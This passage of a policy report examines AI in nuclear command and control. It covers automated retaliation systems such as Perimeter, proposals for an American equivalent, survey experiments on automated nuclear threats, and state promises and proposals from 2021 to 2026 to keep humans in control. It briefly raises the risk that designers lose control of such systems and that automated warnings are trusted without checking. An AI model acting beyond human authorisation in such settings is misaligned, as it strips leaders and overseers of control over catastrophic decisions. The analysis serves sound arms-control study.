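These differences remove most of what made Perimeter defensible. Perimeter let leaders wait for proof of an attack, whereas the proposed American system would act before there was any. A system that is always on would also spend nearly all its time running when an attack is very unlikely, which is when an alarm is most likely to be false.

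A president who wanted proportionate replies might well also include one for a five-missile attack in the menu of approved responses. The system would then have a preapproved response to the kind of small, odd alarm that made Petrov suspicious in 1983.

Lowther and McGiffin are more cautious than their title suggests. They call AI "no panacea", say that its failures are numerous and take seriously the fear that designers might lose control of what they build. They point out that a program can master the board game Go through repeated play, but that nuclear war allows no such practice. They write that AI is perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and pick a planned option, and that even there it would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They mainly want the government to face the loss of decision time, and say that whether the United States builds such a system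 is not their primary concern. The article therefore makes a stronger case that the problem exists than that AI would solve it.

### What the critics said

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed that the problem existed. He argued that over long distances, Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles, so they give the president more time, although their targets are harder to predict. Poseidon could hit ports and coastal cities but not inland targets such as Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but they had been able to for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where none of these weapons would find them.

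Similarly, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field (2019, *Strangelove redux*) that a country that can always retaliate can tolerate some variation in the speed of an attack. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but an automatic launch would not stop missiles already on their way and could at most destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired. It might save American lives mainly by deterring an attack, and submarines that could survive a first strike already provide much of that deterrence.

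Submarines do not fully solve the problem of a dead president, because their crews still need an order. O'Brien suggests some cheap remedies. The government could use more mobile command posts, restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft or, as Britain does, give submarine commanders a "letter of last resort" containing sealed instructions for use if the government has been destroyed. Such a letter is a form of pre-delegation, which carries the risk that an officer acts wrongly. But the officer would open it after an attack, when there is time to look for other evidence that the country has been destroyed.

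O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the information in a real crisis. Both players in Go can see every stone, but in a war the enemy feeds false data to the sensors and then destroys them, along with the networks that carry their reports. AI has become much better at handling messy and conflicting information since 2019, which weakens part of this objection, but a better model still can't recover data from a satellite that has stopped transmitting.

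O'Brien still wanted AI used as a decision aid, for example to connect pieces of intelligence. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts connected them only in January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Software that made the connection at once would have been invaluable.

Horowitz warned that people can let even an aid replace their own judgement. Field describes a study of pilots who had told researchers they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they said there had been corroborating evidence when there had been none. Presidents who expect to check an AI's assessment may be similarly wrong about what they would do with only a few minutes to decide.

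### Automation as a way to make threats believable

Both Perimeter and the American proposal are meant to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (the same Michael Horowitz) examined a more aggressive use, in which a state invades a neighbour and threatens nuclear war against anyone who helps the victim. Such threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, since the other driver now has to swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work similarly, because the computer would not take the consequences into account unless somebody had programmed it to.

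Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

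| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 members of Parliament (MPs) |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it make people readier to back down? | Yes | Same direction, not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
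| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Yet between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. It did not, perhaps because any nuclear threat, automated or not, had already raised that support close to its limit.

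Participants in the first study were told that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second study left this out because a real system might include an override, and the effect on backing down was then not statistically significant. The effect may depend on nobody being able to stop the machine, but the difference between the studies could also be noise, since both estimates pointed in the same direction.

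The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated even though they did not think automation made nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, and so more cautious. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would be an easier excuse to give voters for backing down. The study did not test either explanation.

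There are other reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Each MP read both versions, which provided more data from a small sample but made it easier to guess what the researchers were comparing. The automated version also included an additional public announcement by Putin, which may have made him look more committed regardless of the automation. And answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to risk a nuclear attack on London. The experiments show that automation can shift opinion somewhat in one scenario, which suggests why a government might be tempted to use it.

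Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, name several kinds of government that might be tempted to automate nuclear command. A state may fear losing its leadership to a first strike, as the Soviet Union did, or fear that AI will let an enemy win a conventional war very quickly. It may also be losing a war and want to frighten its opponent into stopping. Secure second-strike forces help with the fear of a first strike but do less against coercion, since British MPs still moved by nine points even though Britain has nuclear weapons.

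States may be more tempted to bluff about having an automated retaliation system than to build one, because a fake system that people believe in gives the same leverage with no risk of malfunction. Proving that a system is real is hard, because a state would have to reveal code in which its enemy might find a weakness. For example, the Roanoke Times (1993) reported that some American intelligence analysts still thought a system like Perimeter unlikely but possible, even after Blair had published a detailed description based on interviews with its designers.

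In the experiments, intelligence agencies had removed any doubt that the machine existed. In a real crisis the target would have to guess, though Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a modest chance that it exists could make a government hesitate. A state that wanted to be believed would have reasons to demonstrate the system publicly and to leave out any override, which would also make it more dangerous. If other states had been caught bluffing, an opponent might not believe a leader who really had switched one on.

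## Promises to keep humans in the decision, 2021 to 2026

Even a government that does not want to build a machine that can launch nuclear weapons would be safer if its rivals could not build one. Governments usually arrange such limits by treaty, and the obvious candidate is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). It recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear powers and commits them to pursue disarmament, while its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

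### Amending the Nonproliferation Treaty

Any party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can propose an amendment under Article VIII, but a majority of all the parties must vote for it. That majority must include all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The same combination of states must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Any one of the five nuclear powers can therefore block an amendment banning autonomous nuclear weapons.

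A successful amendment would still not cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

All five say they want humans in control, but they have struggled to agree on much less than a ban. The treaty's review conferences cannot change its text and only try to agree on a closing document. The conferences of 2022 and 2026 both failed, and according to the Arms Control Association the 2026 failure was the third in a row. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the chair in 2026 had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. An amendment on AI would probably run into the same disputes over disarmament. Some states without nuclear weapons might also object that a rule on how to operate them implies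 permission to keep them.

### What states promised instead

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers each affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Most of them have since made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements, which vary in scope.

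| Promise | What humans are to control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political commitment |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | The carrying out of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" | US law, worded as a statement of policy |
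| UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems that include AI | Recommendation |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| Russian report to the same conference | No specific step; human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National policy |

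None of these is a binding international agreement. Section 1638 has the force of law, but only in the United States, and Congress can repeal it. A later government can drop any of the national policies.

Britain promised in June 2022 to keep political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", wording that allows for AI in those systems. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons to stay under human control. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse that principle. The Arms Control Association lists no similar statement from Israel or North Korea.

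Resolution 80/23 has the broadest scope. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies requiring that command systems containing AI stay under human oversight and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes its opening condition, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which lets states that want disarmament support the rule without accepting the weapons. The same article cites the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which calls the resolution a "major steppingstone" because it moves the debate beyond simply the idea of keeping humans in control. The resolution's weakness is the word "oversight", which could mean having a human in the loop or only a human on the loop.

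Some attempts to spread these promises have failed. The State Department's 2023 draft of a declaration on the responsible military use of AI contained the sentence about "informing and executing", but the published version left it out. The wording returned in 2024 in the closing document of a military AI summit in South Korea, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed.

### Talks in the autumn of 2026

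Presidents Trump and Xi met twice that autumn and discussed AI both times. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) includes sentences from both governments' announcements. These are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI. They concern AI in general and do not mention nuclear weapons.

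After the second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This would cover a nuclear launch without naming it.

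The Chinese account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it records no agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement remains the clearer text on nuclear weapons because it mentions them explicitly and both governments published it.

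Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for further commitments. In September 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, urged UN members to sign a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, called on all nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

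### The launch decision and the information behind it

If a president relies on software to assess an attack and list the possible responses, the software shapes what the president believes and can choose. A president who then picks a response from the list still satisfies the Biden–Xi statement, at least on a narrow reading of "decision". The choice also satisfies the principle in Section 1638, which concerns what happens after the president has decided.

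The 2022 paper and the American report of 2026 cover this case because they apply to the steps that inform a decision, but how much they require at those steps is less clear. An analyst who reads the software's summary and passes it on is involved, but may have no independent way of checking it. The American wording also changed slightly. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises one "in all cases" but no longer mentions each critical action. The drafters may have meant the same thing, but a lenient reader could conclude that one person somewhere in the process is enough.

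"Decision" has a wider meaning in military use. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes nuclear decision-making as including assessment, review and consultation, and treats carrying out the decision as a separate function. If the two presidents meant "decision" in that sense in 2024, they promised much more than human control of the launch itself. Neither government has said which sense it meant.

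The gap matters more as militaries use more AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped analyse "vast data streams". His predecessor had said in October 2024 that AI gave commanders a "decision advantage", and saw potential for integrating nuclear and conventional capabilities more effectively. These statements show that the command uses AI in the stages before a decision, where the promises are vaguest, but they do not show that AI assesses missile warnings or drafts nuclear options.

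ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, treats the US–China statement as "only the starting point." The conversation covers where AI is starting to enter command and early warning, and whether better data reduces the risk or only speeds up escalation.

Some of the AI that could affect a nuclear decision is outside nuclear command. SIPRI points out that states may use AI-enabled conventional weapons against an opponent's nuclear command infrastructure. And if a country runs nuclear and conventional operations through shared systems, as the Pentagon plans to, an attack meant to disrupt conventional forces could look like an attack on the nuclear ones, a misunderstanding that a promise about who decides on a nuclear launch does not prevent.

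### Undefined terms

The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition of human control. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns a person authorising a weapon to engage specific targets, so it gives little guidance on warning software, which does not engage targets.

In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. The objection has some merit, since a vague term in a binding treaty can lead to disputes. But Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is at least as vague, and its objection would be more persuasive if it had proposed a definition.

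A promise to keep humans in the decision would have to define what counts as a human decision. Russia could fairly call the role of Perimeter's duty officers decisive, but it could say nearly the same of a fully automatic version that the leadership had to switch on. Defenders of Lowther and McGiffin's AI could likewise argue that a human had made every decision, because a president had approved each response beforehand. To exclude such systems, a promise would need to require that a person approve the launch after the warning arrives. For that approval to mean anything, the promise would also need to specify what evidence the person must be able to see.

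### Checking that states comply

Arms control has mostly dealt with things that can be counted. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, puts the strategic launchers of the United States and Russia at fewer than 800 each and China's at about 550. He argues that states could monitor a freeze at those levels remotely. Software is much harder to check. An inspector who saw an officer at a console would not learn whether the system could act without the officer, and engineers could change the code the next day. Inspection would also require a state to show its code to a rival. A state trying to prove that it had automated retaliation would face the same obstacle.

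How much inspections matter depends on why a state would cheat. A state that automates launch to frighten opponents has to tell them, so the main reason to automate secretly would be to reassure its own leaders, as Perimeter may have done. States with missile submarines at sea have less need for that reassurance, so a promise not to automate the launch itself may hold fairly well without inspections.

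The incentives are worse for AI that informs the decision. Faster analysis is useful whether or not a rival knows about it, and a government can convince itself that its officers are still checking the results. Verification would help most with this kind of AI, but it would also intrude most on military secrets.

### Proposals to give the promises force

Kimball suggests several measures that states could adopt together or write into a binding agreement. One is to keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. The machine Kallenborn imagined would then be unable to send a launch order, however confident its assessment. This separation does not depend on the quality of the AI, and engineers can test it by trying to pass a signal across the gap. But it would not stop a wrong assessment from reaching a president, or a false alarm from sending bomber crews to their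 aircraft, as one did in 1980.

A related idea is to build "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use until a person approved it. These would help only if designers placed them early enough for people to look for contrary evidence. The block would also have to hold when communications fail, which is when commanders worried about losing the ability to retaliate would most want an exception.

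Kimball would also bar AI from selecting nuclear targets or revising attack plans during a war. Such a ban would go further than most existing promises because it limits what software may contribute even when a human makes the final choice. Military planners would probably resist it. The case for the ban is that a president with only minutes to decide can reject the listed options but can hardly devise a new one.

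Several of the proposals aim at openness. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball asks for regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations and independent audits of whether militaries follow best practice. Reports would be easier to obtain than inspections, and Resolution 80/23 already calls on states to publish their policies. A government could leave out its most sensitive systems, but even partial reports would let others ask what that government means by "human control".

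Kallenborn also wants states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. This proposal may do more than the others, though it is not really about AI, because it would give the people in the loop time to check a machine's output.

A binding agreement looks unlikely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Separate talks on autonomous weapons that November left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, because of opposition from countries including the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

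Perry World House is more hopeful about AI in nuclear command than about arms control in general, because governments are already worried about AI for other reasons. It answers the common objection that the technology changes too fast for any agreement to last by arguing that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover systems that will still be taking shape for years. It also expects AI's commercial origins to help, since negotiators can refer to testing standards that are already partly public. That seems right for testing methods, but those standards help less with confirming what a particular command centre has installed.

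### Would leaders ever give up the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that all this effort guards against something no leader wants. It reports that fear of it has reached the UN, the US Congress and summits between Washington and Beijing, and has become an argument for limits on advanced AI in California. That fear was also among the reasons the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been.

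Soviet history partly supports the sceptics, if Surikov was right that the chief of the General Staff rejected a fully automatic trigger. But the Soviet leaders' reluctance to delegate authority to their generals also helped produce Perimeter. A leader who fears disloyal officers may find a program easier to trust because it cannot plot against anyone. Because leaders love power, they are unlikely to hand over the decision while they are alive and reachable, but they might still arrange for a machine to make it after their deaths.

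The sceptics' view also helps explain why governments made these promises so easily. Perry World House says that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons on its own, though they have not formally renounced such a system. If nobody intends to build one, governments would give up little by formally banning it, and a ban might still restrain a government that became desperate in a losing war.

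Keeping humans in the decision would not prevent dangerous human choices. Kimball, who supports stronger rules on AI, concedes that the world already depends on a handful of people with sole authority over nuclear weapons, who may act irrationally. A human in the loop can start a war even when the information is accurate and the software works correctly.

A ban would also not cover AI that advises. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat quoted in Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), accepts that AI could help leaders understand a situation and identify threats more accurately. But he worries that its speed would leave less time to deliberate and that it would carry biases and false information into military responses. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* calls such fears "not unfounded" but says they cover only a small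 part of what analysts should be discussing. Perry World House likewise considers any individual model less important than the training, doctrine and routines of the organisation that uses it. For a warning officer, those routines include whether there is time to look at the raw sensor data and whether anyone is punished for overruling a machine that turns out to have been right.
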